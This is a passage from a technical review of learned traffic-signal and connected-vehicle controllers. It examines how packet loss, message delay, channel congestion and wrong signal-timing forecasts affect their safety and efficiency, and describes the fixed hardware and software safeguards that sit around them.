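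| Average loss | One copy, independent | One copy, bursts | Two copies, independent | Two copies, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 86.1% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 17.5% |

Bursts of loss made little difference when each message was sent once, but mainly reduced the benefit of sending a second copy. If each copy is lost independently with probability p, both are lost with probability p², so a second copy reduces a 40% loss rate to 16%. If both copies meet the same channel state, the loss rate falls only to about 37%, because a burst usually destroys both. Sending the second copy later would make it more likely to get through, but its information would be older when it arrived.

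### What to put in the gap

Because a neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, the program has to supply a value even when no message arrives. Zero is the easiest choice, but it can also be a real measurement, such as the vehicle count in an empty lane. Fan and Chung, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for CAV Cooperative Merging Considering Communication Failure*, give each automated car data on the six nearest vehicles and fill the unused places with zeros when there are fewer than six. They also fill in zeros when a message is lost, so a car whose message fails looks the same as an absent car. An extra input that marks data as missing would let the controller distinguish the two cases.

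Another choice is to hold the last value received. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs in Mixed Traffic* (Cai and Bouroche, 2024) uses this method and gives the example of a vehicle that last reported a position of 100 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second. Half a second later, the vehicle will be at 115 metres if its speed has not changed. The held position makes the gap ahead look 15 metres shorter than it is, so the car behind may slow down unnecessarily. The held speed is more dangerous, because the car behind keeps planning for 30 metres per second even if the car ahead has started to brake.

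A prediction is usually better than a held value. The age correction for late messages gives the correct 115 metres in this example. But if the car ahead has been braking at 6 metres per second squared since its last message, the predicted position is 0.75 metres too far forward after half a second and 12 metres too far after two seconds. The error grows with the square of the message's age, so a controller should stop relying on the prediction after a short time.

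It can only do so if it has the age as an input. Xu and colleagues add the age of the latest data to each car's inputs, together with the car's own previous command, so a car can learn to respond differently to old reports. Bansal and Gangwani use age to combine reports from several senders, with the weights

w_i = e^(−0.3τ_i) / Σ e^(−0.3τ_j)

where τ_i is the age of report i in steps. A new report and one that is five steps old get weights of 82% and 18%. The weights always add up to 1, however, so if the only report is five steps old, it gets a weight of 100%. The formula favours newer data over older data but has no effect when all the data are equally old.

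Outdated messages can be worse than no messages. In another of Bansal and Gangwani's tests, the robots combined their detections of nearby objects. Losing messages did no harm, because each robot could already detect the objects in its own area. Outdated messages added objects that were no longer there, and the detection score, which counts both missed and false objects, fell to 14.0 out of 100, while robots that never communicated scored 95.8. Bansal and Gangwani recommend a "circuit breaker" that cuts off incoming messages when the channel gets bad enough. A car could then follow the vehicle ahead using its own radar, and a signal could go back to using its detectors or a fixed plan.

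### HALight's test with broken links

In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how packet loss affects learned traffic signals that send messages to each other. Each intersection has its own controller because intersections differ in lanes and phases. Its inputs are the current phase and, for each incoming lane, the number of vehicles and how many are waiting. The reward falls by one for every waiting vehicle.

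During training, each lane has a set probability at the start of each simulated hour of losing its data for the whole hour. Zeros replace the missing counts, so a full lane can look empty. A recurrent network, which acts as a memory, and messages from adjacent intersections help the controller cope with the missing data. Every ten seconds, each controller sends its neighbours eight numbers between 0 and 1. Training shapes these numbers, which have no assigned meaning, and Hu and colleagues describe them as a hint of what the sender is likely to do.

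The system was trained for 10,000 simulated hours on each of two road networks in Hangzhou, one with nine intersections in Xiasha and one with 16 in Gudang. The table gives the average travel time in heavy traffic. The two learned controllers used for comparison also have recurrent networks but exchange no messages.

| Controller | Xiasha, all lanes (s) | Xiasha, 40% of lanes missing (s) | Gudang, all lanes (s) | Gudang, 40% of lanes missing (s) |
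|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 212.3 | 212.3 | 333.0 | 333.0 |
| Het-MAPPO-RNN, no messages | 189.5 | 209.8 | 304.8 | 317.0 |
| HAPPO-RNN, no messages | 189.7 | 213.3 | 305.0 | 391.5 |
| HALight | 189.4 | 208.0 | 304.2 | 314.3 |

Missing lane data removed about a third of HALight's advantage over the fixed plan in Gudang and most of it in Xiasha, but HALight was still the fastest controller on both networks.

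Hu and colleagues then disturbed the links between intersections for the Gudang controllers, with 40% of lanes missing. The controllers had trained only with perfect links. In one test, up to 50% of messages were lost and replaced with zeros. In another, messages arrived up to five steps (50 seconds) late. In the last, the controllers sent messages less often, down to one every 50 seconds. In every case, average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds, or 0.2%.

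### Robust controllers or unimportant messages

The HALight controllers may cope well with lost messages. Alternatively, the messages may hardly affect their decisions, in which case losing half the messages would change little.

A test at 100% loss would distinguish between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues tested only up to 50%. If travel time stayed near 314 seconds with no messages, the messages would contribute almost nothing after training. If it rose to, say, 340 seconds, the messages would be useful, and the small change at 50% loss would be evidence of robustness.

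The other results give mixed evidence about how much the messages help. When every lane had data, HALight was less than a second faster than either controller without messages. With data missing from 40% of lanes in Gudang, it was 2.6 seconds faster than Het-MAPPO-RNN and 77 seconds faster than HAPPO-RNN. If the messages save only 2.6 seconds, losing half of them might add about 1.3 seconds, so a change of 0.6 seconds is not very surprising. But HAPPO-RNN uses the same training method as HALight, which suggests that the messages save much more than 2.6 seconds.

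The messages may mainly make training more stable and matter less afterwards. The delay test fits this explanation, because messages 50 seconds old worked almost as well as new ones, even though the queues at a neighbouring intersection can change completely in that time. The two comparison controllers can't show whether the explanation is right, because both learned to work without messages from the start.

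A test at 100% loss would be hard to interpret because the receiving controller might respond badly to the zeros themselves, even if the missing information was worthless. A working sender would rarely produce eight numbers that are all close to zero. A second run could replace each message with the sender's average message. If traffic slowed only with the zeros, the fault would be in how the controller fills in for missing messages.

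It is also unclear how much information the loss test removed. Besides the eight-number message, each HALight controller uses a 16-number summary of its neighbours' current state. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the test blocked these summaries too. If it did not, the controllers still received fresh data from their neighbours when half of the messages were lost.

Bansal and Gangwani's benchmark shows why a baseline without messages is useful. Packet loss had no effect on their object-detection task, but the robots did equally well with no communication, so this result was not evidence of robustness. In the navigation task, the no-message baseline was 3.6%, so a method that still reached most of the points under heavy packet loss would have shown robustness.

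HALight's result also applies only to messages between intersections, which are fixed in place and could be connected by cable. Reports from moving cars would instead affect the lane counts, and missing lane counts added about ten seconds to the average trip in Gudang. The test provides no evidence about safety, because the simulation had no yellow interval and Hu and colleagues measured travel time, queues, waiting and throughput but not conflicts.

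### Vehicle-following and merging

Packet loss can be more dangerous when messages set a car's speed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and brake equally hard, but the second learns of the braking only by radio. The gap shrinks by two metres for every tenth of a second before the second car responds. At ten messages a second, losing four in a row shortens the gap by eight metres.

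*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) models lost messages in a platoon that follows written rules. Each car receives the acceleration that the car ahead is aiming for and keeps the last value if a message fails. In one version, losses are independent. In the other, a fixed number of losses follows every message that arrives. If cars send ten messages a second and four are lost between arrivals, 80% of messages are lost, but a new value still arrives every half second. Engineers can calculate the smallest distance between cars for this fixed pattern. Independent losses have no maximum gap between arrivals, so engineers can only calculate how likely a collision is.

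The framework checks the distance between two cars throughout braking, because they can collide while slowing down even if their simulated stopping positions are apart. It also limits the error between time steps. If that limit is 0.1 metres and the smallest calculated distance is 0.5 metres, the cars in the model never get closer than 0.4 metres.

No such calculation exists for learned controllers, so researchers have to test them. Cai and Bouroche simulated one human-driven car followed by five CAVs on a straight road with no intersections. They included packet loss in training and compared three learned controllers at different loss rates. They used a relative congestion index, where a score above 2 means heavy congestion.

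| Controller | 10% packet loss | 30% packet loss | 50% packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training, smooth actions | 1.247 | 1.326 | 1.449 |
| Separate training, smooth actions | 1.253 | 1.387 | 1.597 |
| Separate training, direct actions | 1.392 | 1.517 | 1.684 |

"Smooth actions" means that the neural network produces a range of likely accelerations, from which the program draws one, while "direct actions" means that it produces a single value. Between the lowest and highest loss rates, congestion rose by 16% under the best of the three controllers and by 21 to 27% under the other two. The reward penalized unsafe gaps, but Cai and Bouroche did not report how often these gaps or collisions occurred at the higher loss rates. Their results are therefore evidence that message loss slows traffic, but they do not show how dangerous it is.

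With DCT-MARL, a controller by Xu and colleagues, each car learns which other cars' messages to use. The choice depends on how much another car's behaviour affects the receiving car's best action and on whether the other car's messages are getting through. The researchers tested it on a platoon of six vehicles whose leader reproduced stop-and-go driving recorded on a California highway. The messages passed through the simulated radio channel described above, which lost some and delayed others.

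In a platoon, a small disturbance at the front can grow as it passes backwards, until the last car has to brake hard. Xu and colleagues measured this by averaging the squared errors in each car's gap and relative speed. Under a written rule that gives less weight to poor links, the error rose from 0.109 for the first follower to 0.312 for the last. Under a learned controller that allowed for delay but always used messages from the same cars, it rose from 0.114 to 0.279. Under DCT-MARL, it rose only from 0.086 to 0.103. Xu and colleagues did not test the controllers with perfect links, so some of the improvement may come from better driving in general rather than better handling of lost messages. They reported stability and comfort but not low time-to-collision events.

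Fan and Chung counted collisions in a simulation of a ramp joining a two-lane highway. Five of the ten vehicles were CAVs, and the other five had human drivers but sent their positions by radio. The controllers lost 200 points for a collision and 100 for running out of time, and they earned extra points for finishing early.

With 40% packet loss, average speed and completion time clearly got worse, while the collision rate changed less. Fan and Chung attribute this to the large penalty for collisions, which leads the cars to give up speed first. The same trade-off appeared without packet loss, when cars that each learned only from their own reward drove faster but had more collisions than cars that shared one reward. The safety of a learned controller under packet loss therefore depends partly on how its designers balance speed against collisions in the reward.

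They also tested where message loss does the most harm during training, when the controllers learn from a critic, as in CVLight. Losing 20% of the messages sent to the cars had a fairly small effect, but both speed and safety got much worse when the critic also lost 20% of its vehicle data. This problem is easy to avoid because the simulator can give the critic perfect data.

A lost SPaT message leaves a car without current signal timing, even if its data on other cars are perfect.

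### How much data the channel can carry

CoTV needs little data from each car and signal. Guo and colleagues estimate about 40 bytes for a car's speed, acceleration and position, and 8 bytes for a signal's phase. They estimate that the total, including headers, is below 100 kilobits per second. The radio standard they cite, IEEE 802.11p, supports 3 to 20 megabits per second, so CoTV would need at most about 3% of the channel's capacity.

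That estimate covers only the data CoTV needs, but every other message in range uses the same channel. For the whole channel, the load is

load = vehicles × bytes per message × 8 × messages per second

If 200 vehicles each send 300 bytes ten times a second, the load is 4.8 megabits per second, or 48 times the CoTV estimate. A channel running at 3 megabits per second could not carry this load, and one running at 20 megabits per second would use about a quarter of its capacity. Faster transmission needs a stronger signal, so it works over shorter distances.

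The 300-byte message size is an assumption that leaves room for headers and a digital signature. Xu and colleagues used 190 bytes in their simulation, which would give 3 megabits per second for the same 200 vehicles. There can also be many more vehicles. If four roads meet, each with two lanes in each direction, and each car takes up 7.5 metres of lane, 640 cars fit within 300 metres of the intersection. With 300-byte messages, they would produce 15 megabits per second, not counting the signal's own broadcasts.

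A nearly full channel also makes it harder to protect against loss. Sending every message twice would raise the load of the 200 vehicles to 9.6 megabits per second and cause more collisions between messages, which Bansal and Gangwani did not simulate. They did test sending two copies while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so each copy could contain only half of the message. Even on a perfect channel, the robots then reached 34.2% of the points instead of 96.7%, because the shortened messages left out many destinations.

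### Sending fewer messages in dense traffic

Vehicle radios can use congestion control, in which each radio measures how busy the channel is and sends less often, or with less power, when the load gets too high. Suppose the limit is 2.4 megabits per second and each message is 300 bytes. Each car can then send five messages a second when 200 cars are in range, but only about 1.6 when there are 640.

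This often does little harm, because dense traffic is slow. At the lowest of these rates, a car moving at 5 metres per second covers about three metres between messages, not much more than the two metres a fast car covers between messages when it sends ten a second. A fast car beside a traffic jam is an exception. It shares the channel with the stationary cars, so at 20 metres per second it would travel almost 13 metres between messages.

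Lowering transmission power frees room on the channel by shortening each radio's range, but the traffic signal may then stop receiving reports from the back of a long queue, when those reports matter most.

Congestion control can also interfere with how a controller handles lost messages. Suppose the controller removes a car from its records after half a second without a message. At ten messages a second, this takes five losses in a row. At 1.6 messages a second, messages are more than 0.6 seconds apart, so the controller would remove every car between messages even if none were lost. The time limit therefore has to change with the message rate. Training at a fixed ten messages a second would not expose a controller to this problem, and none of the vehicle-following and merging experiments above lowered the rate as traffic grew.

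### Learning when to send

A program can also learn when a message is worth sending. Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, trained such a program for robots that request measurements from a distant server. Each robot must use the delays and losses of its own messages to judge how much the others are sending over their shared wireless network.

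They measure how out of date a robot's data are by their age:

age = current time − time of the newest measurement received

Age reflects both loss and latency. If a measurement takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the next three, sent 0.1 seconds apart, are lost, the age reaches at least 0.5 seconds before a newer measurement arrives.

Controllers work with old data when messages are sent too rarely or too often. Agarwal and colleagues model the network as a queue in which the message at the front has a fixed chance of getting through at each step. If that chance is 50%, each message takes two steps on average, so a robot that sends one at every step adds messages twice as fast as the network can deliver them. After 100 steps, about 50 messages are waiting, and a new one will take about another 100 steps to arrive. At ten steps a second, its data will be about ten seconds old by then. In a traffic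 system, a radio could avoid some of this delay by discarding an old position report when it has a newer one to send.

During training, the chance that a message got through varied between 5% and 100%, so the program was trained on both fast and very slow networks. The reward depended on how accurately the robot tracked the quantity it was measuring. Agarwal and colleagues then tested the program without further training on real WiFi networks with 5 to 50 devices, and on mobile networks where a message and its reply took between 0.07 and 0.83 seconds. It adapted well to this range of conditions. None of the devices was a vehicle, and a tracking error could not cause a crash.

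The same approach could suit traffic. A car standing in a queue has little new information to send, while a car that starts to brake hard should send a message immediately. But if cars send messages only when something changes, a receiver cannot tell whether a silent car is still doing the same thing or its messages are being lost. A minimum rate, such as one message a second, would limit how long that uncertainty lasts, although a car travelling at 20 metres per second would still cover 20 metres between messages.

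## Choosing a vehicle's speed when signal timing is late, lost or wrongly predicted

Green-light optimal speed advisory (GLOSA) and eco-approach are terms for adjusting a car's speed so that it reaches the signal on green. The car has to choose its speed many seconds before the signal changes, so a wrong forecast can leave it approaching a red light too fast.

### From a green window to a speed

Suppose a car is 200 metres from the stop line and travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph. The light is red, and the signal's forecast is green from 16 to 30 seconds from now. To arrive in that window, the car needs an average speed that satisfies

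distance / time until green ends ≤ average speed ≤ distance / time until green starts

The limits are 6.7 and 12.5 metres per second. At its present speed, the car would arrive after 13.3 seconds and have to stop.

A car can't change speed instantly, so it needs a speed profile. If it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it can slow for 2.7 seconds to 12.3 metres per second and reach the line as the light turns green. To arrive two seconds later, it would slow for 4.4 seconds to 10.6 metres per second.

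A planner that treats the signal forecast as certain will choose the earlier arrival because it saves time and lets the vehicle keep more of its speed. *Robust Optimal Eco-driving Control with Uncertain Traffic Signal Timing* (2018) points out that vehicles following such plans often cross just as the signal changes, which risks a collision.

The two-second margin also lets the car check the message against the lamp. At 12.3 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. On the earlier plan, it is 25 metres from the stop line two seconds before the green, so it must rely on the message while the lamp is still red. On the later plan, the car is 21 metres away when the lamp should turn green, and it is moving more slowly, so it needs only 19 metres to stop. If the lamp stays red, a computer that reacts within a quarter of a second can still stop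 the car in time. A driver who takes a second to react would need a margin of about 2.7 seconds.

### One second too late

The distance a car needs to stop depends on how late it learns that it has to:

stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a its braking rate. At 15 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 37.5 metres. One second of stale data adds 15 metres, for a total of 52.5.

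The yellow formula in Colorado's guidelines uses the same calculation. With a one-second reaction and the same braking rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 3.5 seconds of yellow and covers 52.5 metres in that time. A car closer than that when yellow appears can reach the line before red, and a car further away can stop.

This works only if the total delay is at most one second. A car that relies on a one-second-old message and takes another second to react needs 67.5 metres to stop. If it is between 52.5 and 67.5 metres from the line when an unexpected yellow appears, it can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the light turns red. From 60 metres, it would either enter half a second after the light turned red or have to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. Most cars can brake that hard, but CoTV's vehicle agent is limited to 3, so another part of the car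 would have to override it.

A car that has slowed down on speed advice can stop easily but takes longer to clear the intersection. If the intersection and the car together measure 27 metres, the red clearance for traffic at 15 metres per second is 1.8 seconds. At 8 metres per second, the car needs 3.4 seconds to cross. If it enters legally at the end of yellow, it will not clear the intersection until 1.6 seconds after the crossing traffic gets a green light. A speed planner therefore needs a rule against entering slowly at the end of a phase.

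### The driver behind

A human driver behind a CAV may see no reason for it to slow down 200 metres before a signal, and so react late. The gap then shrinks by the drop in speed times the reaction time, just as it does when a braking message is lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, slowing from 15 to 12.3 metres per second shrinks the gap by about 4 metres. A full stop shrinks it by 22.5 metres, which is the entire gap for a driver following 1.5 seconds behind. A wrong forecast can make the CAV stop late instead of slowing slightly and early, and the driver behind gets no message in either case.

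When the forecast is right, drivers behind the vehicle benefit too, because their own motion becomes smoother, as Liu, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues point out. Jayawardana and Wu (2022), in *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, trained a speed controller that cut fuel use by up to 18% when it controlled every vehicle. When it controlled 25% of them, it kept at least half of that saving. They assumed that every CAV near the signal received its messages.

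Their reward also had to penalize stopping at the start of the approach. A car that stops there blocks the vehicles behind it, which lowers fuel use near the intersection because fewer vehicles reach it.

### How well a signal can be predicted

In *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages*, Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) measured how predictable a real signal was, using 36,000 cycles recorded over two months at an intersection in Montgomery County, Maryland. The signal was semi-actuated, meaning it had detectors for the side road and the left turns, and the main road received any time those movements left unused.

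A SPaT message can give the earliest, latest and most likely end of a phase. The side-road phase lasted at least about 35 seconds, to let pedestrians cross, and five seconds longer for each additional vehicle detected. At the start of the cycle, the phase was forecast to end after 38.1 seconds, or after 35 seconds at the earliest and 45.5 at the latest.

If the phase is still running after 35 seconds, it is probably one of the longer ones. The predicted time remaining then jumps by about 2.5 seconds, so a dashboard countdown would go up instead of down. A car approaching at 10 metres per second and timed to arrive as the phase ended would be about 31 metres from the stop line when the forecast changed.

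The average error was between 0.5 and 3 seconds and generally fell as the phase went on. At 12 metres per second, a three-second error equals 36 metres of travel. Errors were larger at a second intersection, where the phases varied more. Using more than two weeks of past data did not reduce those errors, because traffic patterns kept changing.

The direction of the error also matters. A driver who expects a green to last longer than it does may have to brake hard, while one who expects it to end sooner only slows down unnecessarily. If overestimating is four times as harmful as underestimating by the same amount, Ibrahim and colleagues' formula gives the time before which the phase has only a 20% chance of ending. Drivers waiting on the crossing road need the opposite bias, because for them the same moment is the start of green. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest broadcasting different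 forecasts to different approaches.

The limits are also useful if messages stop arriving. The most likely end time goes out of date as more vehicles reach the detectors, but the earliest end of a green and the latest end of a red normally stay valid unless something like an emergency vehicle overrides the signal. A car can plan on these limits, though it will usually slow more than necessary. HONEST-CAV forecasts a single green time for each phase, without these limits.

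### Planning for a range of switch times

Sun, Guanetti and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Eco-Driving Control of Autonomous Vehicles Connected to Traffic Lights*, built the uncertainty into the speed plan. The planner uses written rules rather than learning, and its constraint is

P(t ≥ r + α) ≥ 1 − η

where t is the car's arrival time, counted from the start of red, r is the usual length of the red, α is a random extra delay, and η is the risk of failure that the designer accepts. If η is 3%, the planner allows for a delay that only 3% of cycles exceed. In data from the Maryland signal, that was 11.5 seconds. Because the planner has only a sample of past delays, it adds a little more, and with 1,000 samples it allowed for nearly 12 seconds.

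They simulated an 800-metre route with three signals, each with a 60-second cycle.

| Accepted risk at each signal | Trip time (s) | Fuel (g) | Average chance that the planned arrival is on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact timing assumed | 110.5 | 44.1 | 54% |
| 30% | 111.5 | 45.9 | 75% |
| 10% | 116.7 | 53.3 | 86% |
| 3% | 118.8 | 52.4 | 94.5% |

The most cautious plan took 8 seconds longer and used 19% more fuel than the plan that assumed exact timing. In the last two rows, the chance of a green light is slightly below the targets of 90% and 97%.

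If the plan fails, a separate layer of control on the vehicle has to stop the car to keep it from running a red light. The simulated speed plans did not include that layer. Even with the most cautious plan, about 16% of trips through the three signals would need it at least once, if delays at the signals are independent.

The constraint covers a green that starts late but not the more dangerous error, a green that ends early, because the model fixes the time at which red begins. Sun and colleagues varied the signal's timing but did not delay or drop any messages.

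### Advising less often

Each new forecast can change the recommended speed, and constant small corrections waste fuel. In *Adaptive Frequency Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory based on Hybrid Actor-Critic Reinforcement*, Xu and Zuo (2023) trained a controller that first decides whether to issue new advice. If so, it picks an acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. Otherwise, the car continues as before.

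They tested it in SUMO on one CAV approaching a signal with 20 seconds of green, 20 seconds of red and no yellow. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Waiting, 300 vehicles/hour (s) | Fuel, 300 vehicles/hour (g) | Waiting, 2,700 vehicles/hour (s) | Fuel, 2,700 vehicles/hour (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 7.6 | 81.2 | 6.1 | 81.0 |
| SUMO's written rule | 7.2 | 80.1 | 5.9 | 80.2 |
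| Learned, advice at every step | 5.9 | 85.5 | 4.5 | 83.9 |
| Learned, advice when needed | 1.3 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 73.3 |

Vehicles used more fuel when a learned controller gave speed advice at every step than when they got no advice. If the controller could choose when to advise, fuel use fell by about 10% in both light and heavy traffic.

Xu and Zuo tested no communication faults, so their results do not show whether a controller that advises less often is better suited to a poor radio link. Their signal also followed a fixed plan, so the timing behind earlier advice stayed correct. At an actuated signal, a car waiting for its next advice could hold its speed towards a green that is about to end. The reward does not discourage this, because it penalizes fuel use, stopping and unsuitable speeds, but not entering on red or following too closely. A controller for street use would need to issue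 new advice early when there is an urgent change in signal timing.

### Fixed limits on a learned speed

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put fixed constraints around a learned speed controller. The neural network proposes an acceleration, and a small optimization program replaces it with the closest acceleration that satisfies the constraints. One of them keeps a safety margin to the car ahead:

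margin = gap − 1.8v − 2 − (speed difference)² / 8

All distances are in metres. The last term applies only when the CAV is faster than the car ahead, and allows for braking at up to 4 metres per second squared. The program limits how fast the margin can shrink, so a margin of 6 metres can shrink by at most 6 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero cannot shrink at all. A function used this way is called a control barrier function.

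The other constraints keep the car's speed inside the green window described at the start of this section. In the 200-metre example, the car's speed of 15 metres per second is 2.5 metres per second above the upper limit, so the program would immediately make it brake at 2.7 metres per second squared or more, much harder than in the gentle plan. During training, the reward falls with the square of each correction, so the network learns to propose speeds that need little correcting.

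The program adds a time buffer before the end of green. Suppose the car is 100 metres from the stop line, red is due in 10 seconds and the buffer is 2 seconds. The car must then travel at 12.5 metres per second or more to reach the line within 8 seconds. At that minimum speed, it only just makes it if red comes two seconds early.

Yang and colleagues simulated ten vehicles on a road with four fixed-time signals. In the hardest test, the car in front of a CAV suddenly braked at 4 metres per second squared, and the signal turned red two seconds earlier than predicted. None of the controllers had been trained for either event. The table shows the results with 20% CAVs.

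| Controller | Collisions | Red-light violations | Energy use compared with ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, safety only in the reward | 19 | 17 | −13.2% |
| Learned, limits on current speed only | 13 | 7 | −10.3% |
| Barrier constraints without learning | 0 | 0 | +1.9% |
| Learned, with barrier constraints | 0 | 0 | −21.8% |

The safety comes from the constraints, and the energy saving comes from the learning. The reward also counted the energy use and acceleration of the vehicles behind each CAV. Including them raised the lowest time to collision from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds and saved more energy than considering only the CAV.

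This is good evidence that constraints protect better than penalties in a reward, but weaker evidence of how rare failures would be. The researchers ran each test five times, and a controller that fails one run in five on average has a 33% chance of passing all five. The red-light constraint relies on the reported time of red, so its guarantee does not cover timing errors larger than the buffer.

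Yang and colleagues varied the radio range but did not drop or delay messages, and they left latency to future work. A shorter range means the first message arrives later in the approach. With 40% CAVs, reducing the range from 300 to 100 metres cut the energy saving from 25% to 13% and the lowest TTC from 4.4 to 2.7 seconds. There were no collisions or red-light violations at any range.

### Tests with real vehicles

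In *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) drove an automated car towards a signal 160 metres away and extended the red by 2, 4 or 6 seconds. They compared two planners, neither of them learned. One searches for the speed profile that uses the least fuel, and the other fits a smooth curve to the required arrival time. Both kept replanning with the latest signal timing.

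A score combined travel time and estimated fuel use, and values closer to zero were better. Both planners scored between −5.4 and −5.8, with no clear decline as the red grew longer. Driving up to the line and stopping scored between −8.4 and −9.0. Liang and colleagues conclude that the fuel-minimizing planner coped more consistently, but their comparison is hard to interpret because they define their resilience measure so that higher is better, then treat a rise in it as worse performance.

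The car approached at only 5 metres per second, a speed at which it can stop in about four metres, so the test provides little evidence about safety at normal speeds. Liang and colleagues did not test lost messages.

Fuel savings on public roads are much smaller than in controlled tests. In *Field Testing of Eco-Speed Control Using V2I Communication*, 32 participants each made 64 trips through one intersection, and automated speed control saved about 38% of fuel compared with uninformed driving. Ibrahim and colleagues report that in the GlidePath experiment, automated control saved 22% and drivers who followed advice saved 7%.

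Hao, Wu and colleagues tested eco-approach with actuated signals on El Camino Real in Palo Alto, California. A U.S. Department of Energy summary of field tests lists a 2% saving over all trips on that route and a 6% saving on trips with less close following. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports savings of 0 to 22% from speed advice at actuated signals, depending on whether the car had to speed up, stop or hold its speed. The average saving, weighted by how often each case occurred, was 3 to 4%.

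The actuated signals are only one possible reason for the difference. Drivers also follow advice less precisely than a computer does, and they can't choose their speed when stuck behind other cars. The results cover only fuel use, so they don't show whether drivers braked harder when a forecast changed.

Speed advice has also been used with adaptive signals. Amey, a British infrastructure company, reports a trial at ten junctions on the A45 that included adaptive (SCOOT), fixed-time and vehicle-activated control. Drivers received advice through a phone app over mobile networks and WiFi, without new roadside radios. Halbach (2024) describes a German field system in which one program computes both the signal plan and the speed advice, and a live traffic simulation compensates for the small number of vehicles with radios.

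Otto, Partzsch and Klöppel-Gersdorf (2025), in *Intersection with Highly Adaptive Traffic Lights Can Still Be Suitable for C-ITS*, question the common belief that more flexible signal control always makes forecasts less reliable. They propose indicators of how stable a signal's timing is, which could help a city decide where to offer speed advice.

### When every message is lost

If all messages stop, a car with good sensors can still drive much as an attentive person would, using radar to measure the gap to the car ahead and a camera to read the traffic light. In Yang and colleagues' design, the gap constraint keeps working because its data come from on-board sensors, but the red-light constraint loses its input.

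At 15 metres per second, with one second of delay, the camera has to recognize a red lamp at least 52.5 metres away for the car to stop comfortably. If the camera recognizes the lamp from 100 metres, the car can stop by braking at only 1.3 metres per second squared. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite an early smartphone system that missed or misidentified the signal in 8 to 12% of cases.

Emergency braking offers narrower protection because it typically responds to an obstacle in the car's path, so it may do nothing about a red light until another vehicle or a pedestrian appears. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 16 metres to stop, even if it starts braking without delay. That is too far if a building hides the crossing car until the last moment. Braking that hard also leaves the driver behind little time to react.

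On-board sensors cannot replace a missing signal forecast. A camera can detect a green light but not that it will turn yellow in two seconds, and it cannot measure a queue hidden behind a truck. Sun and colleagues' simulations give a rough idea of how much time and fuel a forecast can save. On the 800-metre route with uncertain signals, a simulated driver who used no forecast and reacted to the light from 100 metres away took 129 seconds and used 91 grams of fuel, compared with about 119 seconds and 52 grams for a car with a cautious speed plan.

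The camera and the radio can also fail together, because a truck ahead can both hide the lamp and weaken the radio signal. If the truck crosses at the end of yellow, the car behind may not see the lamp until it is too close to stop. The car has to stay far enough back to see the lamp in time, or slow down until it can.

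## Fixed safety rules around a learned controller

A truck can hide a signal lamp and weaken a radio signal, but neither fault gives two crossing roads a green light at the same time. Fixed rules, some in software and some in hardware, stand between a learned controller's choice and the lamps. Most need no radio data. The rules prevent the worst signal errors but still allow some dangerous ones.

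### Rings and barriers

US engineers usually number an intersection's phases the same way. Oregon Department of Transportation's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval* assigns phases 2 and 6 to the through movements on the main road, and phases 1 and 5 to its left turns. Phases 4 and 8 are the through movements on the side road, and phases 3 and 7 are its left turns.

The phases form two rings, phases 1 to 4 and phases 5 to 8, and only one phase in each ring can run at a time. A barrier separates the main road's phases from the side road's, and both rings must cross it together. As FHWA explains, this structure keeps eastbound and southbound through traffic from running together but lets northbound and southbound traffic do so.

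Eight phases make 28 possible pairs. Requiring one phase from each ring leaves 16, and requiring both phases to be on the same side of the barrier leaves eight. On the main road, phase 1 or 2 can run with 5 or 6 (2+6, for example), and on the side road, phase 3 or 4 can run with 7 or 8. These eight pairs are the actions available to the signal controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained. Left turns under this controller always have their own green arrow, so none of the pairs sends vehicles across each other's paths.

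### One illegal request

Suppose phase 2 serves 45 mph traffic and has been green for 3 seconds of its 10-second minimum. A faulty learned controller then requests green for phase 4, on the side road, while phase 2 stays green.

The list of permitted pairs should stop this request, because 2+4 is not on it. If a software error sends the request anyway, it reaches the signal controller in the roadside cabinet, which runs its own timing rules. An outside program normally influences these rules instead of switching the lamps directly. AASHTO/ITE/NEMA's *NTCIP 1202 v04.07b* (2025), a draft standard from US associations of road agencies, traffic engineers and equipment makers, lets the program call for a phase, hold it, omit it or force it to end.

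The signal controller stores the minimum green, yellow and red clearance times for each phase, and which phases may run together. It can therefore treat the request only as a call for phase 4. Phase 2 must first finish the remaining 7 seconds of its minimum green, then run 4.3 seconds of yellow and 1.4 seconds of red clearance, so phase 4 can turn green no sooner than 12.7 seconds after the request.

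The signal controller may also be faulty, or a switch that powers a lamp may stick, so that both greens light up. A separate device in the cabinet, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the lamp circuits. EDI's *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor NEMA TS-2 MMU2 Enhanced Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2016) describes a present-day model, in which wire jumpers soldered onto a removable card define which signals may be green together. No jumper joins phases 2 and 4, so if both are green, the monitor releases a relay that switches the whole intersection to flashing. The lights flash until someone resets the monitor, and a power cut does not clear the fault.

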